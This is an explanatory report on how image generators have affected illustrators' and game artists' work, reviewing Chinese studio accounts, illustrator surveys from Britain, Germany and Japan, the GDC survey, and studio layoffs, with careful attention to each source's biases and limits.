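# Generative AI's effects on illustrators, concept artists and game artists

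## Image generators and the 2023 reports from Chinese game studios

Illustrators draw pictures for other people's products, such as book covers, posters, packaging and album sleeves. Concept artists design the characters, places and objects of a game or film before anyone builds them. "Game artist" is the wider term for anyone who makes a game's visuals, including the 3D artists and animators who turn designs into what the player sees. Game studios employ some of these people on salaries and buy the rest of their art from outside suppliers. Most illustrators have no salary and live on commissions, which are single paid jobs. For each commission, the client supplies a brief that describes the picture they want, often with sample images.

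DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared within months of one another in 2022. All three are image generators, AI systems that make pictures from a written description or another picture. Early image generators often got hands and limbs wrong. In *游戏生图提速100倍后，人工智能还是碰壁了*, Pu Guannan, founder of the Chinese game company Xingchen Wushuang, told Peng (2026) that his team now finishes a game's concept images in a day or two, sometimes in hours, at almost no cost. The same work once took a month or two. He still buys 3D models from human suppliers because the generated ones he tried fell short of the standard of mainstream 3D games.

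An artist can lose work to an image generator without anyone being dismissed. A client may generate a picture instead of commissioning it, offer less for the commission, or pay the artist only to correct a generated image. A studio may also cut its art team. Headcounts show those cuts, but there is no record of commissions that clients never offered. Evidence about freelancers therefore relies on self-reported loss, meaning work or income that artists attribute to AI, without a check against the client's decision.

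Even artists can find it hard to tell whether AI caused a drop in their income. In 2023 Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, profiled Santiago Bautista González, an illustrator in Guadalajara who earned about $1,500 in a good month on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. In January his income dropped by a third. He saw that Fiverr had opened a section for AI artists and guessed that this was the reason. He then began selling Midjourney pictures himself, and orders for his hand-drawn work went up too.

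### Viola Zhou's report

In April 2023 Rest of World published Viola Zhou's *AI is already taking video game illustrators' jobs in China*, which Kotaku, Futurism and much of the games trade press then retold. Zhou's article draws on interviews with seven game illustrators, a recruiter, the head of an art studio, an independent developer and a few players. Rest of World also contacted NetEase, which responded, and Tencent and miHoYo, which did not. That is a good range of sources for one article, but it includes only the artist's account of each lost job, not the client's.

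Amber Yu, a freelance illustrator, used to charge 3,000 to 7,000 yuan ($430 to $1,000) for a promotional game poster. One poster, of a woman in traditional dress performing a lion dance, took her a week. She said those jobs had vanished since February 2023. Game companies instead offered her small jobs fixing the lighting or a skewed body part in AI-generated pictures, for about a tenth of her old rate.

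At that price Yu needs ten corrections to earn what one poster brought in. It is harder to tell whether her hourly pay fell, since it would be unchanged if a correction took a tenth as long as a poster. She clearly has less work, and she has lost the part of the job that took skill. She called it "despicable" that algorithms built on decades of human drawing might replace the people who drew, but she said "I have to eat" and planned to train an AI system on her own pictures.

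Yu had to infer why the posters stopped, but another Chinese artist heard the reason for his lost work from his client. The artist, who used the name Zhang when he spoke to the Chinese outlet Guokr, had agreed to draw 65 sketches at 120 yuan each, or 7,800 yuan in total, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's site. The company liked his first draft and paid for it. Days later it told him that an AI tool would do the rest, at about two cents a picture, and showed him the results, which he thought were pretty good. This is only one case, but the explanation came from the person who made the decision.

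Accounts from inside the studios are more mixed. Xu Yingying worked as an illustrator at an independent art studio in Chongqing that designs for major Chinese developers. The studio had 15 character design illustrators and laid off five of them in early 2023. Xu thought image generators were partly to blame, and estimated that two people "could potentially" do the work of ten. People tend to quote this estimate without mentioning the actual layoffs, which were proportionally smaller. Replacing ten people with two would be an 80% cut, while the studio had cut a third of its character design illustrators, and not all of that because of AI.

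A game artist at a leading company in Guangdong reported a far larger productivity gain. Her colleagues once drew one scene or one character a day, and with AI they could make 40. Those 40 were candidates for their bosses to choose from, and a game does not need 40 times as many characters just because drafts are faster to make. She described people fearing layoffs and staying late to out-produce each other, but no job losses yet.

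Two other interviews concern work that companies used to outsource or give to junior staff. Xiao Di, an independent developer, said developers like him once hired art studios for illustrations but now generated characters and backdrops themselves. An illustrator in Shanghai said game designers, who are not artists, were using AI to draw treasure chests and gold coins.

Zigi Mo, who ran Huanxiong Studio in Chengdu, was less pessimistic. His studio had adopted Midjourney and Stable Diffusion that year, and he said the tools had replaced nobody because they could polish an illustration but could not come up with a design that met a client's specific needs. This is the reverse of Yu's work, in which she polishes images that her clients have generated. Both arrangements can exist in the same industry, but employers have reasons to play down replacement. That applies to Mo and also to NetEase,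 whose spokesperson described its tools as a way for artists to work faster.

Players also slowed the adoption of AI. In February 2023 they noticed that an illustrator had used AI on a poster for the mobile game *Alchemy Stars*, and the developer, a Tencent studio, promised not to use AI-made artwork. Some players told the site that they did not mind generated avatars and costumes but would pay less for them.

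### The 70% figure

The most widely repeated figure came from Leo Li, who recruits for game companies in Hangzhou and told Zhou that illustrator jobs had fallen by about 70% over the previous year. He named regulatory pressure, a slowing economy and the AI boom as causes, but was tentative about AI, saying bosses "may be thinking they don't need so many employees." The article includes neither the job counts behind the figure nor an estimate of how much each cause contributed. It is also unclear whether Li meant jobs across China, in Hangzhou, or only those he handled.

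The phrase "illustrator jobs" is also ambiguous, since it could mean openings or existing positions. He probably meant openings, because those are what a recruiter works with, and the trade site App2Top read him that way. A studio with 100 illustrators could cut its openings by 70%, from ten last year to three this year, and still employ everyone it had.

The decline Li described ran from roughly April 2022 to April 2023. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion only reached the public in the summer of 2022, Zhou dated their use by Chinese game companies to "the past few months", and Yu's poster work stopped in February 2023. Some employers may have held off hiring because they expected these tools, but image generators still explain the later part of the decline much better than its start.

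The licence freeze fits the earlier part better. A publisher in China needs a government licence before it can charge for a game. The regulator stopped approving games in July 2021 and resumed in April 2022, and Zhou reported that the freeze drove thousands of developers out of business. A studio that cannot sell its next game does not need anyone to design its characters, so a freeze affects illustrators early.

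The market also shrank in 2022. Revenue fell by 10.33%, the sharpest drop in eight years, and the number of players fell for the first time in nearly a decade, according to the industry's annual report, cited in *“Covertly Using” Generative AI in China's Gaming Industry* (Guo and Wen, 2025). Companies cut staff, froze hiring and abandoned projects. Illustrator openings would have fallen that year even without image generators.

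Guo and Wen describe an industry that adopted AI because it was short of money, under the slogan "reduce costs and increase efficiency". On their account, the downturn and the technology both contributed to dismissals, so AI was not just an excuse. A studio with a shrinking budget dismisses an illustrator more readily when it has another way to get the picture, and a percentage split between the two causes doesn't describe that decision very well.

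Later reports left out most of this. Kotaku's *Fans Are Already Revolting Against AI That Make Their Games Feel Cheap* attributed the 70% to AI and regulatory setbacks, omitting only the economy. Game World Observer described the industry's rapid adoption of AI and wrote that "as a result" illustrator jobs in China had plummeted. Furqan (2023), in *AI Takes Over 70% of Game Illustrator Jobs in China*, blamed AI alone in the opening sentence, writing that it had caused 70% of game illustrators to lose their jobs. Li's remark, with its other two causes, appears a few paragraphs later.

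Harrison Dupré wrote in *AI Is Already Putting Videogame Illustrators Out of Work in China* that Xu's studio had laid off 15 illustrators because of image generators. The studio had actually laid off five out of 15, and Xu had partly blamed AI. Li is the only source any of these articles gives for the 70% figure, so the fact that several of them repeat it adds no evidence.

### Yicai and Bloomberg

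*Game Animators Laid Off as AI Starts to Take Over* (Liu and Liu, 2023) provides independent support, because its reporters found their own sources. It appeared in the Chinese business outlet Yicai a few days before Zhou's story. Wang Si, director of special effects at a company that does outsourced work for games, told the reporters that layoffs had run through the first three months of the year and that about 30% of the staff had gone. Many of those who left were "key animators" in the English text, which is probably a translation of *yuanhuashi*, the Chinese game industry's word for concept artists.

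Wang said that AI raised these artists' efficiency by almost 50%. With a 50% increase, a third fewer artists could produce the same number of pictures, which is close to the 30% of staff that the company had shed. This may be a coincidence, since the 30% covers all staff, not only artists. But Wang's estimate is much more modest than Xu's, in which two people do the work of ten, and is closer to what both companies had done by the spring of 2023.

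A games veteran who went by Qiang Zi said that outsourcing companies used to charge at least 8,000 yuan to draw a character and could now do it for about 2,000, with AI making the picture and people improving it. It is unclear how much of that drop came out of the companies' margins and how much out of artists' pay. According to a social media post, one company of 50 people had switched entirely to touching up generated characters, more than 100 a day.

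Some art designers at game developers told Liu and Liu that the real reason for the layoffs was the suspension of game licences, though they conceded that AI was one way for companies to cut costs. But Huang Yimeng, founder of the Shanghai developer XD, blamed AI directly. He wrote on Twitter in March that he had spoken with two game companies that were relying less on outsourcing firms, and that one had ended its contract with an art supplier. Under either explanation, suppliers lose work first, because a developer can drop a contract more easily than it can dismiss its own staff.

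*Video game studios are so scared of A.I.* (Mochizuki and Zhang, 2023), a Bloomberg report from July 2023, covers studios across Asia and is mostly about costs and expectations. Its clearest example is Gala Sports, a Hong Kong-listed company that built its own tools from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney to make realistic 3D heads. An outside supplier had needed two weeks and charged up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) for the task, which Gala now did in half a day. Gala stopped commissioning this work, but the account is Gala's own, and the report does not cover what happened to the supplier's artists. The example also seems slightly at odds with Pu's complaint in 2026 that AI could not make usable 3D models, although making a head for a sports game is a narrower job than making everything in a mainstream 3D title.

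In Japan, the reporters found sellers of generated art. Crypko, a tool for making anime characters, cost ¥4,980 a month plus ¥980 for a commercial licence on each image, while an outsourced character illustration typically cost ¥100,000 ($720) or more. Ten characters in one month would cost ¥14,780 instead of about ¥1 million. This comparison leaves out the cost of the human artists who still had to finish the pictures. Yuta Hanazawa, a former producer who had started a company to sell machine-drawn game illustrations, charged half the usual price. Both figures come from people with a product to sell, but clients could immediately cite them when negotiating with illustrators.

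The job losses in the article are forecasts. The unnamed head of a major Japanese studio was preparing for half of his programmers and designers to become unnecessary within five years. Serkan Toto, an industry analyst, thought AI might eliminate whole job categories, and he named quality control, debugging, customer support and translation, but not art. Yosuke Shiokawa, who ran a four-person studio, used AI to add objects and backgrounds that his team would otherwise never have attempted, so no artist lost a job.

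The five years are not up yet. In September 2026, Amber V (2026) reported in *Background and prop artists, assistant programmers cited as game industry jobs most affected by generative AI in Japan* that, according to a firm called Hiraku Agent, demand may be declining for basic tasks and for work traditionally done by younger or less experienced people. This is a much narrower group than half of all designers, but such a decline could make it harder to get a first job in the trade.

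### Chinese game art in 2025 and 2026

No systematic count of art jobs at Chinese game companies appears to exist for any year since image generators arrived, and companies have little reason to help produce one. Guo and Wen interviewed nine people in the industry between 2023 and 2025. One, a publishing manager, said that everyone was using AI in secret and that a company replacing workers with it would never give that as the reason. If the manager is right, companies' stated reasons for layoffs will understate AI's role. Artists' own reports of losing work to AI can overstate it, because artists whose employers give no reason have to guess.

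The heaviest loss in Guo and Wen's study was again at a supplier, a small art outsourcing team. An artist there said that clients had turned to AI, that his company had laid off over half of its employees, and that it might go bankrupt. Two interviewees from the buying side broadly supported his account, saying that small, mid-sized and large studios were using AI to make simple assets they had once outsourced. Four of the nine interviewees had lost jobs over the previous four years, but they attributed this to restructured projects. Guo and Wen make clear that nine interviews cannot show how common any of this is.

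The 2023 reports give some indication of which pictures are at risk. Interviewees reported that companies were wary of using generated art for characters, costumes and card images, because players pay for those and inspect them closely, but were much more willing to use it for backgrounds. Makers of simple web games, who risked offending fewer loyal players, used AI drawings more or less directly and stopped outsourcing the work. Even where a human still draws the character, the client may now generate reference images for the brief, which settles some of the design before the artist begins.

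According to the digest published with Caixin's *Video Game Studios Bank on AI Future* (2025), a review of mid-year reports from 23 listed Chinese game companies found that most used AI for purposes such as making assets, translation and advertising. The only specific layoff figure in the digest is for an Israeli studio, which cut a quarter of its staff. In *AI Transforms Video Game Development in China, Slashing Production Times* (Zheng, 2025), Lin Rui, an art director at Shengqu Games, said that artists had once wanted AI only to help with drawing, but start-ups were now exploring systems that make complete games on their own.

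Pu told Peng in November 2026 that his team uses AI to generate the first images in minutes, revises them until they fit the design, and only then brings in the concept artist, who works on them together with the AI. He did not say how many artists he employs. He did say that 3D modelling and rendering make up over 80% of the cost of a console game, and that AI had not yet saved him money there. By his account, concept artists face the largest change but account for a small part of the budget. Yang Qi, art director and co-founder of the studio behind *Black Myth: Zhong Kui*, said in August 2026 that his team, by contrast, was avoiding generative AI for design and assets. He said he was not opposed to it but saw no need to rush, according to GamingBolt's *Black Myth: Zhong Kui Studio is Avoiding the Use of Generative AI*.

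The recent Chinese evidence on fees and outright dismissals comes from related trades. A digital artist known as Tudou_man told Liu (2026), in *头部也有焦虑”，第一批用AI的设计师开始找新出路*, that top advertising illustrators used to get 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for a picture, that few could now, and that it had become hard to persuade clients that something so easily made was worth the money. The founder of an advertising agency said in the same article that project budgets were falling every year, partly because of AI and partly because clients were spending less on marketing overall.

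The comics artist Zhu Gengfu told Zhang (2026), in *一位漫画家的AI对抗赛*, that he had earned over 50,000 yuan a month for about ten years with a Hangzhou animation company. In early 2026 the company switched entirely to AI-made comic dramas, and he lost his job along with about a hundred colleagues. By his account, its staff fell from more than 200 to about 50. Zhu still publishes comics, now under his own name, and in July he was drawing for fans at a convention in Guangzhou for 58 yuan a picture. He earns roughly his old income from the two combined, but works much more for it. He expects AI to replace him eventually because of his cost, not the quality of his drawing.

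## What illustrators report in surveys

The accounts of Yu, Zhang and Zhu don't show how many other artists have had the same experiences, but trade associations have tried to find out. In 2026 the Association of Illustrators, which represents British illustrators, surveyed 549 of them about generative AI, a category that includes image generators as well as systems that produce text or sound. Li Yongbo (2026) summarised the results in the Beijing News, drawing on The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. In the survey, 46% of respondents reported losing work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025.

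Many of the remaining commissions had also changed. Some 62% of respondents had found generated images in a client's brief or mood board, and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw such an image. Yu's clients in China had offered her similar work three years earlier. In Britain, 31% of respondents had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had clients who wanted the work sooner. Comics artists reported both losing jobs to AI and taking jobs redrawing its output (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*).

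Li also reports how much money respondents lost, but only for those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount. Over the previous 12 months, more than half of this group had lost at least £2,500, 40% at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. A typical British illustrator charges £350 a day, according to Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), so the median loss equals roughly seven to fourteen days of paid work. Multiplying these sums by the number of illustrators in Britain, or even by 46% of them, would be misleading because the figures exclude illustrators who only suspected a loss or couldn't estimate its size.

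More than half of all respondents had earned less from illustration over the past year, and 22% had lost more than half of that income. (Li's Chinese could also mean 22% of those whose income fell, which would be a little over a tenth of all respondents.) These figures include income lost for any reason, such as a publisher's bankruptcy, and not only income lost to AI. The association warned against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, and pointed to the weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets.

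British artists' incomes were falling long before 2022. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, put visual artists' median self-employed income at £12,500 in 2023, 47.5% less in real terms than in 2010. Martin Kretschmer, the centre's director, said in the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* that the decline seemed to run "across the board, from illustrators to photographers and fine artists". Image generators were on the market for little more than the last year of that period, so they can explain very little of the decline, though they may be adding to it now.

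### Who answered the British survey

The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the questionnaire behind the 2026 figures, opens with the statement that "Generative AI is changing how illustration is commissioned, how it is valued". It then lists changing briefs, reduced fees and shorter deadlines as effects some illustrators already see, so respondents read about several of the harms before they reached the questions. The association said it would use the answers for "campaigning and direct conversations with government", and asked respondents to pass the survey on to other illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. It explicitly invited people whom AI had affected "not at all", but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

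This leaves the survey open to self-selection bias, which arises when people affected by a problem are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 illustrators have lost work to AI, and they are twice as likely to answer as the other 700. If 20% of the 300 and 10% of the 700 answer, the survey has 60 respondents who have lost work and 70 who have not. Those who have lost work then make up 46% of respondents, although they are only 30% of the illustrators.

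The factor of two is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one. A bigger survey would not help, because with 10,000 illustrators in the example and 1,300 respondents, the answer would still be 46%. The questionnaire's introduction nevertheless includes the line "The more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes".

Self-reports can also understate losses. A client who generates a picture has no reason to tell the illustrator who drew the last one, and the illustrator only notices that fewer emails arrive. Zhang knew why he had lost his sketches because the company told him. An illustrator who isn't told may answer "no", or may wrongly guess "yes" when the client had run out of money. Illustrators who have left the trade are also less likely to receive the survey, and some of them may have lost the most. Illustrators' own answers are not enough to determine whether the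 missed losses outnumber the mistaken ones, but records of actual payments, such as those kept by freelance platforms, avoid some of these problems.

### The rise from 32% to 46%

Self-selection distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure, provided the bias is the same each year. If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely as others to respond in both years, the true shares would be about 19% in 2025 and 30% in 2026, still a large rise. But if the association's sample was representative in 2025 and skewed towards those who had lost work in 2026, the true share could have been around 30% in both years.

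The association seems to have recruited respondents differently for the two surveys. In 2025 it surveyed its own members in response to a government consultation on copyright and AI, according to *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles. In 2026 it circulated a survey for people to share across the trade. The blog is careless with the 2025 survey elsewhere, saying that a third of illustrators suffered "five-figure losses" when the average loss among those affected was £9,262. If the blog is right about the recruitment, the two samples are not strictly comparable. However, both surveys concerned AI and served a campaign, so members with a grievance had a reason to answer in 2025 too.

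Isabelle Doran, who heads the Association of Photographers, gave the same 32% and £9,262 in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, but did not say how many people the figures were based on. Li says the association's 2026 report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, but does not make clear whether the 32% came from that survey. Even if only 100 people had answered in 2025, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 14 points, so the size of the sample matters less here than who was in it.

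The wording of the question may also have changed. Li specifies that, in the 2026 result, the client chose generative AI. The Independent described the earlier figure as nearly a third of illustrators "losing commissions or having projects cancelled" because of generative AI. Both are journalists' paraphrases, and the actual questions may have been more alike.

Li also writes as though respondents were saying whether they had ever lost work to AI, not whether they had lost any that year. Among the same people, the share who have ever lost work can only rise. If the two surveys had reached the same illustrators, 14 of every 68 who had lost nothing by 2025, or about one in five, would have lost work to AI for the first time before the second survey. That would be a serious loss, but it would not mean that AI took more work in 2026 than in the year before.

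The mix of respondents could account for part of the rise, but not all of it. In 2026, 60% of respondents who considered themselves members of a marginalised group had lost work, compared with 36% of the rest. The overall figure was 46%, so about 42% of respondents must have belonged to such a group. At the same rates of loss, the overall figure would have been 41% if only 20% of respondents had belonged to one, and 36% if none had.

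The evidence of a trend is better in Germany, where the illustrators' association Illustratoren Organisation asked illustrators nearly the same questions two years apart. In the summer of 2025, 63% of its 856 respondents felt the effects of image generators, up from 23% in 2023, according to its *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025). Members made up 94% of respondents in 2025 and 90% in 2023, so the samples were at least similar in that respect. "Feeling the effects" is vaguer than losing a commission, but a change in who answered is unlikely to explain a 40-point increase.

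In the German survey, a larger share of illustrators had raised their hourly rates than in 2023, but 58% wanted more illustration work than they had. The obstacle they named most often was a shortage of commissions. Losses in Britain probably also rose between 2025 and 2026, but the 14-point difference is not a reliable measure of the increase.

### Other surveys of artists

The Society of Authors, a British union whose members include illustrators, ran an earlier survey in January 2024. It sent the survey to its 12,500 members and to other authors, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey* (2024), and received 787 responses, equal to about 6% of the membership. Respondents also included novelists, poets, journalists and translators, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Of the illustrators, 26% had already lost work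 to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). If 100 illustrators responded, that figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

The 26% figure was reported again two years later. In January 2026 the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators and three other organisations published *Brave New World?*, a campaign report calling for regulation of generative AI. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* described the report as built on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, but according to the Association of Photographers' press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), the organisations had drawn on existing surveys and published information. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* repeated the 26% figure without its date and added that 37% of illustrators said AI had reduced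 their earnings. Some of them had presumably kept their commissions but been paid less for them.

In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) vetted their respondents more carefully. They surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 343 came through online communities and first had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. The other 35 came through an artists' convention or through artists the researchers trusted. Of all respondents, 61% said AI had disrupted their employment or business. 54% said it had reduced their income, while 43% chose the neutral answer, which presumably means little or no change.

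A portfolio shows that a respondent is an artist, but it can't confirm that they lost a job because of AI, and it doesn't prevent self-selection. 99% of the respondents disliked generative AI. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they presented the survey as a study of effects on the workplace, which may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views. They also note that most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe, and they don't claim to represent all professional artists. Besides illustrators, the sample includes graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists. Still, 33% of the artists reported shorter deadlines, which is close to the 27% in Britain.

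The State of Illustration 2025 survey covered illustrators' working lives in general, including contracts, income and mental health. Hireillo, a company also known as Hire an Illustrator, surveyed 1,500 illustrators worldwide and found that income growth was declining, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025).

Declining growth could mean that income rose by less or did not rise at all, and the article's headline, that income is not rising, suggests the second. Either way, the result cannot show how much work illustrators lost to AI, because they may replace a lost commission with another, and earnings may rise or fall for many other reasons.

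The lowest figure comes from a survey by the Freelance League of Japan. About 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers reported losing at least 10% of their income to generative AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, which cites the Japan Times. This includes 9.3% who had lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% who had lost more than half.

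A few months later, the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators. Over the past year, 22% had earned less because of generative AI, nearly twice the share in the earlier survey, and 9% had earned more, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. Sales fell by at least half for a fifth of those with lower incomes, or about 4% of all respondents. The two Japanese surveys' figures are much closer for losses that large.

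### Why the figures range from 12% to 61%

| Where the figure appears | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 549 UK illustrators, 2026 | Lost work because a client chose generative AI | 46% |
| European Writers' Council | Illustrators among 787 UK authors, 2024 | Lost work to generative AI | 26% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, 2025–26 | AI disrupted employment or business | 61% |
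| Jiang and colleagues | The same artists | AI reduced income | 54% |
| The Decoder | Creative workers in Japan | Lost at least 10% of income to AI in the past year | 12% |
| The Asia Business Daily | About 300 visual creators in Japan, 2026 | Lost any income to AI in the past year | 22% |

Much of the variation between surveys comes from differences in the questions. An illustrator who loses one £200 job to Midjourney and finds another to replace it that week has lost work to AI, but has not necessarily lost 10% of a year's income. Wording can make a large difference even among the same respondents. Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 54% said AI had reduced their income, while 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn income.

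Recruitment probably affects the results too, since a survey about fees should attract fewer people with a grievance about AI than a survey about AI does. In one fee survey, reported in ZURB's *The 21% who feel paid and what they have in common*, about 60% of illustrators said that AI had affected their work or income in the past year. A third of those, or about 20% of all respondents, said "significantly". This is well below the 46% in Britain, but self-selection cannot explain the whole difference, because a significant effect is also a stricter test than a single lost job.

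Illustrators also work for different kinds of clients. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that publishers firmly discouraged AI, while advertising clients were less strict. ZURB's breakdown is consistent with this, with 24% affected in publishing and 40% in motion work. A survey of mostly book illustrators may therefore give a lower figure than one of mostly advertising illustrators, even if both ask the same question at the same time.

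## Concept artists and game artists in studio surveys and first-hand accounts

Illustrators mostly sell finished pictures, but studios pay concept artists largely for pictures that nobody outside the studio will see. For a new character, the artist first gathers references, such as photographs of armour, old paintings or costumes from other games. The artist then draws dozens of small rough sketches, often just silhouettes, so that the art director can reject most of them before anyone has spent long on them. The director picks one sketch or combines several, and the artist develops the choice into a full design with colours and materials. Finally, the artist draws finished sheets for the 3D modellers who build the character, showing it from the front, side and back, with close-ups of details such as buckles and weapons.

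Image generators are most useful at the start of this process. In 2025 Larian, the Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, used AI to look for references and to rough out compositions, which its artists then replaced with their own work, according to VGC's *‘Holy f*** guys, we’re not replacing artists’*. Artists at Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, have demonstrated using AI later in the process to add detail to character designs and quickly swap their colours, according to *Fortnite Set To Lose Key Crossover Following AI Use* (2026).

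A studio can save paid hours this way even if an artist draws every final design by hand. Suppose a character takes 40 hours: 5 for references, 15 for rough sketches, 10 for the chosen design and 10 for the finished sheets. If an image generator halves the time spent on references and sketches, the character takes 30 hours, and six artists can do the work of eight. If juniors do the references and sketches while seniors do the rest, the studio needs two juniors instead of four, but still needs four seniors. The juniors who lose their jobs also lose the practice of having a director reject their sketches, which is a large part of how they learn.

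The numbers are invented, and a studio may prefer to spend the ten hours on more designs. The saving may also be small. Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that AI had not brought big gains in efficiency, according to Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made*. Some generated pictures also don't replace commissioned work. In *How to Make Great Art*, the game designer Justin Gary (2025) advises designers to keep their prototypes ugly and not to invest in beautiful art until the game is defined. A designer who follows that advice would not commission art for a prototype, so filling it with Midjourney pictures takes no work from an artist.

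### The Game Developers Conference survey

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event in San Francisco, surveyed more than 2,300 people who work in games for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Because the survey also covered layoffs, game engines and the business of games, self-selection by people with a grievance about AI should be weaker than in the surveys of illustrators. GDC acknowledges that the sample overrepresents North America and Western Europe. About 54% of respondents live in the United States and about 1%, or roughly two dozen people, live in China, which is far too few to test the 2023 accounts from Chinese studios.

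Of all respondents, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, and 7% thought the impact was positive. Among the 16% of respondents who worked in visual and technical arts (about 370 people), 64% thought it was negative. That is the highest figure GDC gives for any large group, but it is close to the figures for their colleagues in game design and writing (63%) and programming (59%).

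These opinions about the industry do not measure lost jobs. When GDC asked what guided people's decisions about using AI, the main objections were where the training data came from, how much energy AI consumes and the risk that it will replace jobs. An artist with a secure job may call AI harmful because of how companies trained it, and one who has lost work to it may think its impact is mixed. One director in Washington state reported losing a job to AI but still thought it foolish not to learn the tools.

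The share of respondents who think AI is harmful was 18% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. News reports often quote the increase, and GDC (2026) printed the three figures in its announcement under a heading about opinions hitting a new low. But in the full report, GDC warns that changes to the 2026 survey make comparisons with earlier years difficult, and that reliable comparisons will have to wait until 2027. GDC had rewritten questions and made more effort to reach investors, marketers, support staff and people outside the United States.

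Opinion probably did turn against AI, though. Designers, programmers and artists made up 55% of the 2026 sample, and about 62% of them thought AI harmful. Since the overall figure was 52%, the share among everyone else must have been around 40%. Both shares are above 30%, so a different balance between the two groups could not bring the 2026 result down to that level. Executives and business staff, some of whom GDC had tried harder to recruit, were also more favourable to AI than average, so adding them should have lowered the figure. The size of the rise is still uncertain, because the wording of the questions may also have affected the results.

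About 36% of respondents used generative AI in their jobs. Of those users, 81% used it for research or brainstorming and 19% used it to generate assets (the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game). Those who generated assets made up about 7% of all respondents. This figure probably misses some of the use that matters most to concept artists, since someone who generates twenty pictures of castles to find a mood could reasonably call it brainstorming. The users also may not be artists. Use was much higher among business staff (58%) than at game studios (30%), and a producer who generates a picture for a presentation may be doing what a junior artist used to do.

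### Why studios lay people off

In the GDC survey, 28% of respondents had been laid off in the previous two years. The figure was 33% in the United States, which implies about 22% elsewhere. Nearly half of those laid off had not found another job.

Game designers had the highest layoff rate over the past 12 months, at 20%, compared with 17% for all respondents. The rate for artists was therefore at most 20%, so they didn't stand out as they ought to have if image generators were behind a large part of the layoffs. This comparison isn't decisive, because AI can also do some of the work of designers and writers. Studios may also cut art by dropping outside suppliers, as they did in China. The survey may miss many of those cuts, because only 6% of the respondents who worked at studios were at co-development studios, which make parts of other companies' games.

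GDC also asked what reasons companies had given for layoffs in the past year, and let respondents choose up to three. Respondents most often chose restructuring (43%), followed by budget cuts and market conditions (38% each), cancelled projects (32%) and changes of strategy (31%). Only about 6% chose automation or AI, level with the shares for mergers and for tariffs or rising costs.

The 6% covers all kinds of staff, so the figure for artists alone could be higher or lower. As in China, companies' stated reasons may understate AI's role, since "restructuring" could include a decision to employ fewer artists because of AI. The economist Joseph Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, writes that media firms are reluctant to talk about using AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. Both motives apply to game companies. When GDC asked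 respondents for their own explanations, many blamed mismanagement and greed, and some blamed AI tools, but GDC does not report what share gave each answer.

Many artists would have lost their jobs to the other causes even without AI. Studios hired heavily and investors spent freely during the pandemic, when people stayed home and played more. Demand then fell back, and higher interest rates made money harder to raise. A programmer in India told GDC that leaders had mistaken the boom for a permanent change and gone on an acquisition spree. The programmer thought investors now wanted quick returns so that they could put the money into generative AI. If that is right, artists can lose jobs because of AI even when it produces no usable pictures, and survey questions about replacement would not detect those losses.

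Layoffs are easier to trace to cancelled projects. In July 2025 Microsoft laid off more than 9,000 people, many of them in games, closed the studio The Initiative and cancelled its remake of *Perfect Dark*, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026 Ninja Theory, the British studio behind *Hellblade*, began laying off staff after two agreements fell through, according to VGC's *Hellblade studio Ninja Theory has started laying off staff* (2026). Later that month Auroch Digital, which makes *Warhammer* games, blamed market conditions for cutting about a quarter of its staff, according to Gematsu's *Auroch Digital to lay off 25 percent of staff* (2026).

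The evidence from Ubisoft, the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed*, is less clear. In November 2026 the company laid off another 166 people and opened a generative AI studio (Shanklin, 2026, *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*). *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain* (Kerr, 2026) put the total fall in staff at 5,200 over four years but did not say whether it was related to the new subsidiary. The subsidiary cannot explain departures from years before it existed, and the 5,200 includes every kind of job.

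### King and Larian

The clearest reported link between AI and a studio's layoffs is at King, the Microsoft-owned Swedish maker of *Candy Crush Saga*. In the summer of 2025 it planned to cut about 200 jobs. Anonymous employees told Mobilegamer.biz (*Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools*) that most of the level designers were being laid off after spending months building tools to make levels faster. "Now those AI tools are basically replacing the teams," one said. Copywriters were in the same position.

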